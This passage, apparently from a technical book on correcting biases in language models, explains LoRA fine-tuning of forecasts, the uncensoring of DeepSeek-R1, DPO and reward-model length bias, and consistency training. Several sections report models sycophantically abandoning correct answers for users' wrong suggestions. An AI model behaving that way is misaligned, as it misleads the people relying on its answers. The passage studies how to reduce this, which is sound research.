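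For shares, each prompt listed one share's returns over twelve months, and the target was its actual return in the following month. The prompts left out company names and dates so that the model could not easily recall the share's performance from its pretraining.

The data fall into three parts: a training set for changing the weights, a validation set for helping decide when to stop, and a test set for measuring the result. For shares in the S&P 500 index, Gao and colleagues trained on data from 2001 to 2011, validated on 2012 to 2015 and tested on 2016 to 2024. Splitting by date is stricter than splitting at random because shares tend to rise and fall together, so a random split would put the same market movements into both the training and test data.

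### Changing the weights with LoRA

SFT treats a forecast as a piece of text. For each token of the target answer, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave it and adds −log p to the loss, which training reduces. A target token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1. The loss depends only on these probabilities, not on how close the model's number is to the target. Qwen splits numbers into single digits, so if the target is 18, a model that favours 19 has a low loss on the first digit, but so does a model that favours 10.

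A model of this size has too many weights for most people to train them all, since that takes hundreds of gigabytes of graphics memory. Gao and colleagues therefore used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices instead. A layer of the original model multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W₀. With LoRA, the output becomes

h = W₀x + BAx

The matrix A compresses x into a few numbers, and B expands them back to full length. The rank is how many numbers A produces. If W₀ has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it contains 26.2 million weights. At rank 16, a common setting, A and B each contain 16 × 5,120 weights, for a total of 163,840, or about 0.6 per cent of the number in W₀.

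B starts at zero, so before training the model behaves exactly as it did without the added matrices. After training, the developer can permanently add BA to W₀, and the model runs as fast as the original. The developer can also keep BA separate from W₀ and remove the correction later.

A model that trains for too long begins to memorise its examples. Gao and colleagues guarded against this with early stopping. They checked the model on the validation set during training, stopped when it no longer improved, and kept the best-performing version. The training cost a few hundred dollars of rented computing. They chose an open model because they needed to be able to change its weights.

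### Results on the artificial series

Before training the model, Gao and colleagues tried two prompts. With the one that began "You are a sophisticated rational investor", the coefficient at persistence 0 was −0.472, slightly worse than the original −0.456. The other described extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it, which gave −0.438. After fine-tuning, the coefficient was −0.073 and no longer statistically significant.

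These figures are a poor measure of the warning's effect because they are for persistence 0, where the coefficient is least informative about the size of a reaction. At persistence 0.8, the warning cut the coefficient from −0.315 to −0.155, about half, and at persistence 1 from −0.260 to −0.150. Fine-tuning still did much better, with −0.003 and −0.027. Two prompts are also a small sample, and neither included an instruction to estimate the persistence and calculate a forecast from it. Prompts may do better on biases where the model can already produce the right answer and a reminder is enough.

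Some overreaction probably remains after training. The trained model's coefficient was negative at all six levels of persistence, although the 95 per cent interval around −0.073, from about −0.17 to 0.02, includes zero.

The spread of the forecasts is a clearer guide than the coefficient. The AR(1) rule determines how much the best forecasts should vary, and Gao and colleagues report how much the model's forecasts varied. The table gives both as standard deviations. It leaves out persistence 1, where the best forecasts have no fixed spread.

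| Persistence | Next value: best | Original model | Fine-tuned | Value after next: best | Original model | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 | 0 | 21.2 | 12.1 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 21.7 | 11.8 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 | 9.0 | 25.6 | 16.0 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 21.3 | 35.2 | 26.5 |

Fine-tuning greatly reduced the bias in the model's forecasts of the next value. The original model's forecasts of pure noise varied almost as much as the noise itself, while the fine-tuned model's forecasts had close to the right spread at every level of persistence. The fine-tuned model had evidently learned to tell the series apart, because a model that had only learned to make less variable forecasts would have shrunk them all alike.

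Forecasts of the value after next improved much less, and they drifted upwards. At persistence 0 they should average zero, but their average rose from 3.0 in the original model to 6.0 after training, with a median of 10.1. The drift also grew at the other levels of persistence up to 0.8. The test series are very unlikely to be the cause, because the fine-tuned model's forecasts of the next value averaged almost exactly zero over the same range of persistence. Gao and colleagues do not comment on the drift.

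These poor longer forecasts flatter the headline coefficient. If V₁ is the variance of the newer forecasts and V₂ that of the older ones, and the two are uncorrelated, then at persistence 0

b = −V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

With the standard deviations in the table, this gives −0.44 for the original model and −0.10 for the fine-tuned one, close to the published figures. A large V₂ moves b towards zero. If training had made the older forecasts perfect and left the newer ones unchanged, b would have been −1, even though the model would have been better. The spread shows that the bias shrank a great deal, but a single coefficient was a poor way to demonstrate this.

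### Results on share returns

For shares, Gao and colleagues regressed the model's forecasts on past monthly returns to measure how much weight the forecasts put on each month. They ran the same regression on the returns that actually followed, which shows the weights an unbiased forecaster would have used.

| Weight on the return of | Actual returns | Original model | "Rational investor" prompt | Warning | Fine-tuned |
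|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest month | −0.048 | 0.394 | 0.430 | 0.234 | −0.120 |
| One month earlier | −0.020 | 0.111 | 0.138 | 0.070 | −0.062 |
| Two months earlier | −0.026 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.022 | −0.037 |

When a share had risen by 10 percentage points more than usual in the latest month, the original model raised its forecast for the next month by 3.9 points. The warning reduced that to 2.3 points. The fine-tuned model lowered its forecast by 1.2 points, whereas actual returns were only about 0.5 points lower.

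Gao and colleagues describe the outcome as a correction, and it mostly is, since fine-tuning reduced the distance from the actual weight by about five sixths. But the model overshot and now has a smaller bias in the opposite direction, predicting reversals two and a half times as strong as those that occurred. The training data may explain this, because a model learns the patterns of the period it is trained on, and the training years include the crash of 2008 and the rebound of 2009, when reversals could have been unusually strong.

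Fine-tuning also made the average forecast too high. Shares in the test period returned an average of 1.1 per cent a month, exactly as the original model forecast, but the fine-tuned model forecast 2.9 per cent. Compounded over a year, that is a return of about 41 per cent instead of 14. The regression could not detect this error because it compares shares within the same month, which cancels out any error that affects them all equally. The error matters when choosing between shares and bonds, though not when only ranking shares.

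One probable cause is how SFT handles noisy targets. After similar histories, one training example might have a target of 6 per cent and another a target of −4 per cent, so the model learns to spread its probability over many answers. Gao and colleagues then generated each forecast by always taking the most likely token. Because returns were positive in more than half of all months, a digit will nearly always be more likely than a minus sign, and the model's average forecast will leave out the losses. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the figures fit it. A quarter of actual returns were below −3.8 per cent, yet three quarters of the fine-tuned model's forecasts were about 1 per cent or higher. Averaging many randomly drawn answers to each prompt might remove the error without further training.

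Fine-tuning turned the forecasts from slightly misleading into slightly useful predictions. With the original model, each extra point of forecast return was associated with 0.07 points less actual return. After fine-tuning, it was associated with 0.14 points more, compared with 1 point for a well-calibrated forecast. The warning reduced extrapolation but left this relationship negative, at −0.10. All these forecasts explain only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in returns, which is unsurprising because share prices are very hard to predict.

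### What the held-out test does not cover

The test series were new to the model but had the same format and the same six levels of persistence as the training series. Gao and colleagues do not report how the fine-tuned model handles a differently worded question, or whether the version trained on artificial series also extrapolates less with shares.

The training data also included no series in which trends continue. In an AR(1) process, a run of rises is never a reason to expect another rise. Sales at a fast-growing company can follow a trend that continues, and a model that has learned not to extrapolate trends may forecast them less accurately than the original model.

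Gao and colleagues also write that LoRA preserves the model's general language understanding, but they report no test of it. They argue that the original weights stay frozen and only the forecasting behaviour changes. The original weights do stay frozen, but other behaviour can still change, because every input to a modified layer passes through BA as well as W₀, whether it is a list of returns or a request for a poem. LoRA adds few numbers, which limits how much training can change and makes serious damage less likely, but only before-and-after tests on unrelated tasks can show whether damage occurred.

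### Training out political censorship

Facts, like calculated forecasts, can serve as target answers. In early 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity used them to correct DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with open weights. R1 refused many questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answered them with the Chinese government's position. Perplexity called its corrected version R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

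Fine-tuning can remove such a bias only if it is in the weights. A company can also place a filter between the model and its users, which disappears when someone downloads the model. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, ran a Qwen model on a single graphics card, with no provider in between, and it still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. Such behaviour outside China contradicts, as a general claim, the argument in Takshashila Institution's *Where Censorship Lives On Chinese Open Weight AI Models* (2026) that the censorship works mostly through filters because Chinese regulation applies to services offered to the public. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives a more convincing account of R1, in which the censorship is a substantial but partly editable part of what the model learned, with filters on top.

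Perplexity's method resembles that of Gao and colleagues, but uses people instead of the formula. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, human experts listed about 300 topics that are censored in China. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text on those topics in several languages and used it to find 40,000 prompts, discarding any that contained personal information. It then produced a factual answer and a chain of reasoning in R1's usual style for each prompt, and fine-tuned R1 on these examples. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so training on answers alone could have taught it to skip that step.

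The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity did not disclose the sources of its target answers and reasoning, so nobody outside the company can directly examine the standard it used to correct the model. This weakness matters little for the question of whether soldiers fired on civilians in 1989, but much more for the status of Taiwan, where the choice of words already implies a position.

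Perplexity tested both models on about 1,000 prompts on sensitive subjects and had people and language models judge whether the answers were evasive or sanitised. The original R1 censored its answers to about 85 per cent of the prompts, and R1 1776 censored none. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Perplexity also compared the two models on unrelated tasks. The largest difference on the public benchmarks was on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, where the score fell from 80.96 to 79.8 per cent, a drop of less than one problem.

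Perplexity used the same method to correct a smaller model, which DeepSeek had made by training Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 to imitate R1. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* gives a censorship score of 80.53 before the correction and 0.2 after it, with changes of at most 0.3 points on five public tests of mathematics, reading and knowledge. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that the uncorrected version refused China-related topics that the original Llama would discuss. DeepSeek's fine-tuning had presumably carried R1's censorship into an American model, and Perplexity's fine-tuning removed it, since SFT teaches a model whatever its target answers contain.

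### What other testers found

Microsoft, a competitor, confirmed the main result in a test with 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 had blocked (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*). R1 1776 answered 99.1 per cent of the prompts. Microsoft's own corrected version of R1, trained on nearly nine times as much data (about 350,000 examples), answered only slightly more, 99.3 per cent.

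Microsoft's version may give better answers than R1 1776. It scored 1.3 times as high when a language model judged the answers, though Microsoft chose both the prompts and the judge, so the comparison may favour its own product. Hassan and colleagues describe R1 1776's answers as templated, meaning factual but sometimes not quite to the point. A model trained on thousands of similar answers could easily learn their layout along with their content, and a count of refusals would not show this.

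Refusals are also only part of the bias. Hassan and colleagues asked R1 for the pros and cons of population control, a question that does not mention China. R1 praised the Chinese government's population policy, while R1 1776 listed arguments on both sides.

Ko's experiment shows most clearly the difference between refusing to answer and giving a slanted answer. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, compared the Qwen model with a copy in which someone had suppressed refusals by editing the weights directly. The edited copy no longer refused any question about 1989 and moved somewhat towards Taiwan's position, but it still affirmed in English and in both Chinese scripts that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Removing a refusal reveals the answer the model would otherwise have given. SFT is better for correcting a slant because it trains the model to give a different answer, as long as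 the people who write the target answers do not have a slant of their own.

### When rounding brings the bias back

Companies often quantise a model after training, which means they store each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Rager and colleagues compared two copies of the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776, one with 16 bits per weight and one with 8. The 16-bit copy discussed all the China-related topics they tried, but the 8-bit copy refused ten groups of them. It answered a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 with an apology and no reasoning.

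Perplexity had tested the 16-bit copy but served the 8-bit one to its customers. One of its engineers confirmed this, and the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Rounding can undo fine-tuning because fine-tuning often changes a weight only slightly. If training moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.503 and the compressed copy stores only two decimals, the weight returns to 0.50. If this happens to enough weights, much of the correction disappears while the model's older and more deeply embedded behaviour survives. Rager and colleagues did not establish that this was the cause here, but Ko describes a related case in which 4-bit storage had rounded away much of a deliberate edit to 28 of a model's matrices.

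The remedy is to run the final test on the exact copy of the model that people will use. Anyone with the weights can do this. A customer of a hosted service often cannot tell which copy is running, and has to repeat the test through the service.

### Restrictions inherited from a base model

A company that builds on someone else's open model may inherit its political restrictions without noticing. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community, and found that the Chinese ones were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. Every copy of a model keeps the restrictions in its weights, and so does every fine-tuned version unless the new training data happen to counteract them.

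Hirundo, a company that sells corrections of this kind, says it has found such inheritance on a large scale. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports Hirundo's tests of 17 decision models, small models that decide whether an AI system may answer a request. Other companies built all 17 on Alibaba's Qwen. Hirundo used 496 pairs of requests, each with one about China and one about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere, and measured how much more restrictively a model rated the request about China on a 100-point scale.

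Perplexity's own decision model had a gap of 16 points, according to Leybovich. Perplexity had trained the censorship out of R1, but apparently brought in a milder form of it by using Qwen.

Hirundo's patch is a small update to the Qwen part of each model. Leybovich states that it reduced the gap by 46 to 82 per cent in sixteen of the seventeen models, and that no model lost more than one point of accuracy on a public benchmark of 110,520 requests. The seventeenth model had almost no gap before the patch. The gap in Perplexity's model fell from 16.0 to 4.8 points. The largest remaining gap was 9.7 points, in a model that started at 23.1.

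These are a vendor's figures for its own product, on pairs it wrote itself, and they would be more convincing if someone else had run the test. The design is sound, though, and there is little sign that the patch created the opposite bias. In 303 cases, a patched model blocked only the request that was not about China, which the original model had not done. Leybovich reports that in 298 of these cases the original model had blocked both requests, and the patch unblocked the one about China.

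## Preference training and consistency training

Some tasks, such as writing a reference letter for a nurse or fairly summarizing a dispute about taxes, have no single right answer to train a model towards. People can still compare answers. They can require that a letter for Maria be as warm as a letter for Daniel with the same record, judge which of two summaries is fairer, or require that an answer stay the same when the user hints at a different one. Each of these comparisons can be used to correct a model, and each has its own training method.

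### Swapping the group term

Counterfactual data augmentation trains a model on matched pairs like those used in an audit. The developer copies each training example and changes only the words that indicate the group. Suppose an example asks for a reference for Daniel, who ran a hospital ward for six years, and the target answer begins "He is a decisive leader". The copy asks for the same reference for Maria, and its target begins "She is a decisive leader". Because "decisive" appears equally often with each name, training on the pair doesn't teach the model to associate the word with one name more than the other. Zhao and colleagues, who wrote the WinoBias test, used swaps of this kind in 2018 to reduce gender bias in programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to.

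The method also works for decisions. Suppose the training data contain 100 CVs with men's names, 60 of which got an interview, and 100 with women's names, 50 of which did. Adding a copy of each CV with the sex of the name swapped and the decision unchanged gives each sex 200 CVs and 110 interviews, or 55 per cent. The two sets of CVs are now identical apart from the names, so the name no longer predicts the decision. Swapping does not address whether 55 per cent is the right rate or whether the right people got interviews.

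Some gender swaps make true statements false. A sentence that calls Marie Curie the first woman to win a Nobel Prize becomes false, and so does a statistic about women's average pay. A history of prostate cancer becomes very unlikely when the patient is changed from a man to a woman, and a medical model should not treat the two patients alike. Developers therefore need to filter out historical people, statistics and much of medicine before swapping. Grammar causes smaller errors, since "her" sometimes becomes "his" and sometimes "him".

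A swap also changes only the words on the developer's list. A list of names and pronouns would leave out the hedges and tag questions that mattered in Field's tests.

### How direct preference optimisation works

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, such as two essays on a tax, of which people prefer the more balanced. For one pair, the loss is

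loss = −log σ( β × [ (log π(y₊) − log π₀(y₊)) − (log π(y₋) − log π₀(y₋)) ] )

Here y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer y the probability π(y), and a frozen copy of the original model gives it the probability π₀(y). Each round bracket measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of one answer. β sets the scale, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

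At the start of training the two models are identical, so both brackets are zero. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the preferred answer has gained 2 units of log-probability and the rejected one has lost 3. The difference is 2 − (−3) = 5. Multiplying by a β of 0.1, a common setting, gives 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss is now 0.474.

A difference of 5 means that the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one have risen by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. At β = 0.1 the loss can still fall a long way, so training keeps raising the odds. At β = 1 the same change would bring the loss down to 0.007, and training on that pair would almost stop. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the original.

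The loss depends only on the difference between the brackets. If the preferred answer drops by 1 unit and the rejected one by 6, the loss is again 0.474, even though the preferred answer has become less likely. Other answers then become more likely, and these may include answers that nobody has compared. A developer can detect this by tracking the probability of the preferred answers separately.

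### When the preferences add a bias

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers often use a reward model to choose the better answer. A standard reward model gives each answer a score r and estimates the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 as σ(r₁ − r₂). If the scores favour long or heavily formatted answers, DPO trains that bias into the language model.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measured the effect. They had reward models score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, marked the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest as rejected, and trained two language models on these pairs with DPO. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma 2 9B with a small reward model called GRM. Lengths are probably in characters, though the paper once calls them tokens. The win rate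 is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred Gemma's answer to its own. The adjusted win rate corrects for length.

| Reward model used for the pairs | Mean length | Bold markers per answer | Win rate | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 1,323 | 14.8 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| Uncorrected | 1,538 | 21.2 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| With a length penalty | 1,194 | 18.3 | 50.0 | 61.5 |
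| With a length regression | 1,446 | 20.0 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
| With neurons held fixed | 1,511 | 20.1 | 56.6 | 59.2 |

DPO with the uncorrected reward model made answers 16 per cent longer and increased the number of bold markers by over 40 per cent. The judge also rated the answers higher, even after the correction for length, so the extra text was not all padding. But the judge is itself a language model and may share some of the reward model's preferences, as Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge.

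The uncorrected reward model had scored the longer answer higher in only 55 per cent of pairs. A much larger reward model, with 70 billion weights, did so in 51 per cent, yet training on its choices made Gemma's answers even longer, at 1,669. A reward model's bias towards length therefore cannot fully explain the increase. DPO often lengthens answers, and a developer who checks only whether the labels are balanced could miss this.

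All three remedies in the table change the reward model's scores without retraining it. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character. It made the answers shorter than before DPO and lost almost half of the gain in win rate. The regression estimates the part of each score that length alone would predict, then subtracts it. Shinoda and colleagues' own method finds neurons, or individual units, in the reward model whose activations rise or fall with length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or overlap with the question. It then holds those neurons at their median values so that these features can no longer affect the score through them.

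Holding the neurons fixed lowered quality only slightly, but it also removed only about an eighth of the added length. With another reward model, FsfairX, it left the length practically unchanged (1,612 before and 1,611 after), although the win rate rose by 2 points. With GRM, the win rate and a second quality score both fell slightly, so those results don't fully support Shinoda and colleagues' claim that the method is free of trade-offs.

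Stronger corrections can reverse a bias. One test of reward models has easy cases, in which the better answer is also more polished, and hard cases, in which the worse answer is more polished. FsfairX originally chose the better answer in 88 per cent of the easy cases and 50 per cent of the hard ones. After the length regression, it did so in 60 per cent of the easy cases and 80 per cent of the hard ones, so it had gone from favouring polished answers to favouring plainer ones.

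A reward model's bias towards agreeing with the user is harder to remove than its length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes an attempt to find and delete the direction in a reward model's activations that separates agreeing with a user's suggestion from disagreeing. In one 8-billion-weight reward model, deleting the direction cut the rate at which the model abandoned a right answer for the user's wrong one from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent on one set of questions. In another model of the same size, the rate fell from 50.0 to 36.2 per cent on general knowledge but rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent on school mathematics.

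### Training a model to ignore a cue

A sycophantic model often gives the right answer until the user suggests a wrong one. In consistency training, the developer records the model's answer to a clean prompt, adds a biasing cue such as "I think the answer is B", and trains the model to give its original answer anyway. This doesn't require knowing which answer is right. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, expresses the requirement as f(g(x)) = f(x), where x is the prompt, g adds the cue and f(x) is the model's answer to x. The same formula applies to hiring decisions if g changes the applicant's name.

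Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now long outdated, through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning, without access to the weights. Each of their 10,000 training examples paired a question containing a biasing cue with the model's own answer to the question without the cue. Half of the examples included written reasoning. The cue pointed to a randomly chosen option, so it sometimes pointed to the correct answer. Another 10,000 examples of ordinary instructions helped preserve the model's general abilities.

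Chua and colleagues trained on one bias, a user's suggested answer, and tested nine biases on question sets not used in training. For most biases, the cue always pointed to a wrong option, and the table shows how many percentage points it added to the share of answers that matched it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, the table shows how often the answer changed. The control model had extra training on its own answers to prompts without a cue.

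| Bias | Original | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrong answer in a worked example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The trained bias fell by 86 per cent and the untrained ones by 37 per cent on average. About a third of the improvement on the trained bias also appeared in the control, so that part came from the extra training and not from the cues. The reductions in the untrained biases varied widely. Bias from the order of the options hardly improved, and Chua and colleagues suggest this is because it involves no piece of text that the model could learn to ignore. When training used a single wording of the cue instead of dozens, the untrained biases fell by only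 20 per cent.

### Google DeepMind's comparison

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, compared this method with three alternatives. One was supervised fine-tuning on answers written by an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Another was DPO, with the model's answer to the clean prompt as the preferred answer and its answer to the cued prompt as the rejected one.

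The third alternative, activation consistency training, trains the model's activations instead of its text. For each token that the two prompts share after the cue, and at every layer, the loss is the squared distance between the model's activations on the cued prompt and the original model's activations on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues first tested the method's potential by copying the clean activations directly into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the cued prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer on 86 per cent of questions, up from 49 per cent. When it was instead trained to produce such activations itself, it did so on 64 per cent.

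The table gives this share for three of the five models tested. The last column gives Gemini's accuracy on the same general-knowledge questions without a cue.

| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 67.8 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Older model's answers | 61.8 | 73.0 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| DPO | 72.0 | 72.5 | 73.0 | 89.6 |
| Consistency of answers | 61.7 | 79.5 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
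| Consistency of activations | 64.0 | 80.1 | 86.7 | 87.8 |

The two forms of consistency training did about equally well, which favours training on text, the simpler form, because it requires no access to activations. Training on answers written by another model lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points, presumably because that model was much weaker.

DPO was the best method for the smallest model, but it made Gemini clearly more sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that Gemini already resisted most cues, so in most pairs the preferred and rejected answers would have reached the same conclusion, and training could distinguish them only by incidental differences in wording. If so, dropping those pairs would help.

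### Training on the model's current answers

Fixed target answers have a drawback even when the model wrote them itself, because it may memorise their wording and lose other abilities. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, avoid fixed targets. At each step, the model in training writes a new answer to the cued prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, which receives only the clean prompt, then calculates how probable it would have found each token of that answer. The score for a token is

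δ = log p(token, trained model, cued prompt) − log p(token, original model, clean prompt)

If the trained model gives the answer "C" a probability of 0.6 after the user has suggested C, and the original model gives it 0.1 without the suggestion, δ is log 6, or about 1.8. Training lowers the probability of tokens with a positive δ and raises it for tokens with a negative δ.

Han and colleagues trained three open-weight models on about 14,000 pairs of prompts. Before training, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4 per cent of the time on average. The new method reduced this to 8.1 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent for consistency training on fixed answers. Much of the remaining 8.1 per cent is ordinary error, because a model sometimes picks the same wrong answer even when the user doesn't suggest it. The part caused by the user's suggestion fell to between 1 and 3 per cent.

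The difference in side effects was larger. Training on fixed answers lowered the scores of one model, gpt-oss-20b, by 15 to 35 points on three tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while the new method kept its scores within about 7 points of the original model's. The new method needs more computing because the model has to write new answers throughout training. Han and colleagues also needed token probabilities and a custom loss function, and got both through the training service Tinker.

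### Ignoring users who are right

All these experiments used only wrong suggestions, so a model that ignores every suggestion would pass them. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested what happens when the suggestion is right. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods. Two trained for consistency, one in answers and the other in activations. A third matched attention patterns, the numbers that set how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The fourth used reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option about as often with the suggestion as without it.

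Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Before training, on questions that the models got wrong by themselves, either kind of suggestion moved them to the suggested answer more than half the time. After training, both did so far less often, and the two reductions differed by at most 7 percentage points on average for any method. Gupta and colleagues also tried training the model on correct target answers to teach it when to accept a suggestion, but this mostly weakened the training's effect on both kinds.

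The correction also depended on the cue's position in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues had placed every training cue before the question. When they moved the cue to the end of the prompt, the methods that match activations and attention removed less than a tenth of the sycophancy. Training on answers with cues in four different positions solved this but halved the effect in Llama when the cue came first. The models were small and answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so larger reasoning models may do better. Evaluations still need to include cues that suggest the correct answer and cues in new positions, because a test without them cannot detect either problem.

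The standard of correction determines whether a model should ignore the cue. An applicant's name should carry no weight in hiring, so ignoring it is correct. A user's opinion is usually weak evidence, so the model should take it into account. Suppose a model assigns A and B equal probability, and users who choose between them are right 70 per cent of the time. If a user says "I think it's B", the best estimate for B is 0.7. Moving to 0.95 would be sycophantic, but consistency training requires the model to stay at 0.5, which discards the evidence in the user's opinion.

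Gupta and colleagues point to work by Wang and colleagues (2026) that trains models by rewarding correct answers when half of the cues are right. Those models kept their performance when the cue was right. But this method needs known answers, which consistency training was meant to avoid.

Consistency training also assumes that the clean answer is a good one. Africa and Mani (2026), whose results Gupta and colleagues summarise, applied it to models that had deliberately been made sycophantic and found that it made them more sycophantic. Similarly, if a hiring model is biased even without seeing a name, for example because of the wording of the CV, training it to give the same answer with a name added would presumably entrench that bias.

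### Losses written for fairness

A developer who controls the loss function can put the standard of correction directly into it:

total loss = language loss + λ × penalty

For hiring, the penalty could be the squared difference between the probabilities of "yes" for two versions of a CV. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.50, the penalty is 0.01, and a λ of 10 adds 0.1 to the loss. A model that rejected everyone would avoid the penalty, just as it would pass a matched-pair audit, so the language loss has to preserve the quality of the decisions. Raising λ gives equality more weight relative to quality.

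Such a penalty tends to reduce only what it measures. *Fine-tuning LLMs with Cross-Attention-based Weight Decay for Bias Mitigation* (Haque, Fu and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the model's structure instead. It adds a layer that compares each input token with a short list of sensitive words, such as "he" and "she", and gives each association a weight according to its strength. The layer multiplies the largest 40 per cent of these weights by 0.2, and the model combines the result with its ordinary representation of the text before predicting the next token.

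Haque and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100,000 short biographies. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the added layer lowered a score for gendered words in the model's output from 0.86 to 0.34, and a score for associations between gendered and other words inside the model from 0.58 to 0.19. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, rose from 15.4 to 22.6. In Llama 3 8B, the gendered-word score fell from 0.90 to 0.55, the association score stayed at 0.64, and perplexity rose from 19.9 to 47.0. The loss of quality was substantial for Llama 3, though Haque and colleagues call it slight.

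The association result for Llama 2 also looks partly lucky. Haque and colleagues chose the multiplier of 0.2 because it did best on this same model and dataset. The association score was 0.67 with a multiplier of 0.1 and 0.34 with a multiplier of 0.3, and such jumps between neighbouring settings suggest that the score depends a good deal on chance. The gendered-word score has a different problem, because a biography of a woman that never uses "she" scores perfectly, whatever stereotypes it contains.

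### Correcting a bias without sharing people's attributes

Many of these methods require data on which group each person belongs to, and a developer may have no right to that information. A bank, for example, might hold its customers' payment records but not their ethnicity. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between a developer, who has the task data, and an auditor, who has similar data labelled with the sensitive attribute. Both start from the same frozen model and exchange only LoRA matrices.

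In the most successful version, the auditor trains a set of LoRA matrices to recognise the attribute, such as sex, and sends them to the developer without the data or the final classifier. The developer then trains separate matrices for the task, with a penalty meant to keep them from using the same directions as the auditor's. The penalty as printed in the paper would reward overlap instead, presumably a misprint. In two other versions, the developer subtracts the auditor's matrices from the model, or the auditor and developer take turns training, with the auditor's training aimed at making sex harder to recognise. Subtraction brought no clear benefit, and taking turns reduced some gaps but lowered accuracy.

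Kamalaruban and colleagues tested the scheme only on a model that classifies photographs of faces, so its value for language models is unknown. The penalty clearly helped in one of the four tasks, recognising baldness. After ordinary training, the share of bald people whom the model recognised as bald differed by 43 percentage points between men and women. The penalty reduced this gap to 2 points with no loss of accuracy. However, bald women are rare in such photographs, and the original gap varied widely between training runs. In the other three tasks, the gap started at 7 points or less and changed little.

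The scheme protects privacy only partly. The auditor's matrices contain no personal records, but they give the developer new information that makes the sexes easier to tell apart. Kamalaruban and colleagues suggest formal privacy guarantees as a next step, but warn that these could weaken the correction.

### The access each method needs

| Method | What people have to supply | Least access that is enough |
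|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual augmentation | Examples with answers, and swapped copies | Hosted fine-tuning of a closed model |
| Consistency of answers | Clean and cued prompts | Hosted fine-tuning of a closed model |
| DPO | Pairs with the better answer marked | Hosted fine-tuning, where the company offers DPO |
| Consistency on current answers | Clean and cued prompts | Hosted training of an open-weight model |
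| Penalty on answer probabilities | Matched pairs and a formula | Hosted training of an open-weight model |
| Consistency of activations | Clean and cued prompts | Full weight access |
| Attention-based weight decay | Training text and a list of sensitive words | Full weight access |
| Exchange of LoRA matrices | Task data from the developer, group labels from the auditor | Full weight access for both |

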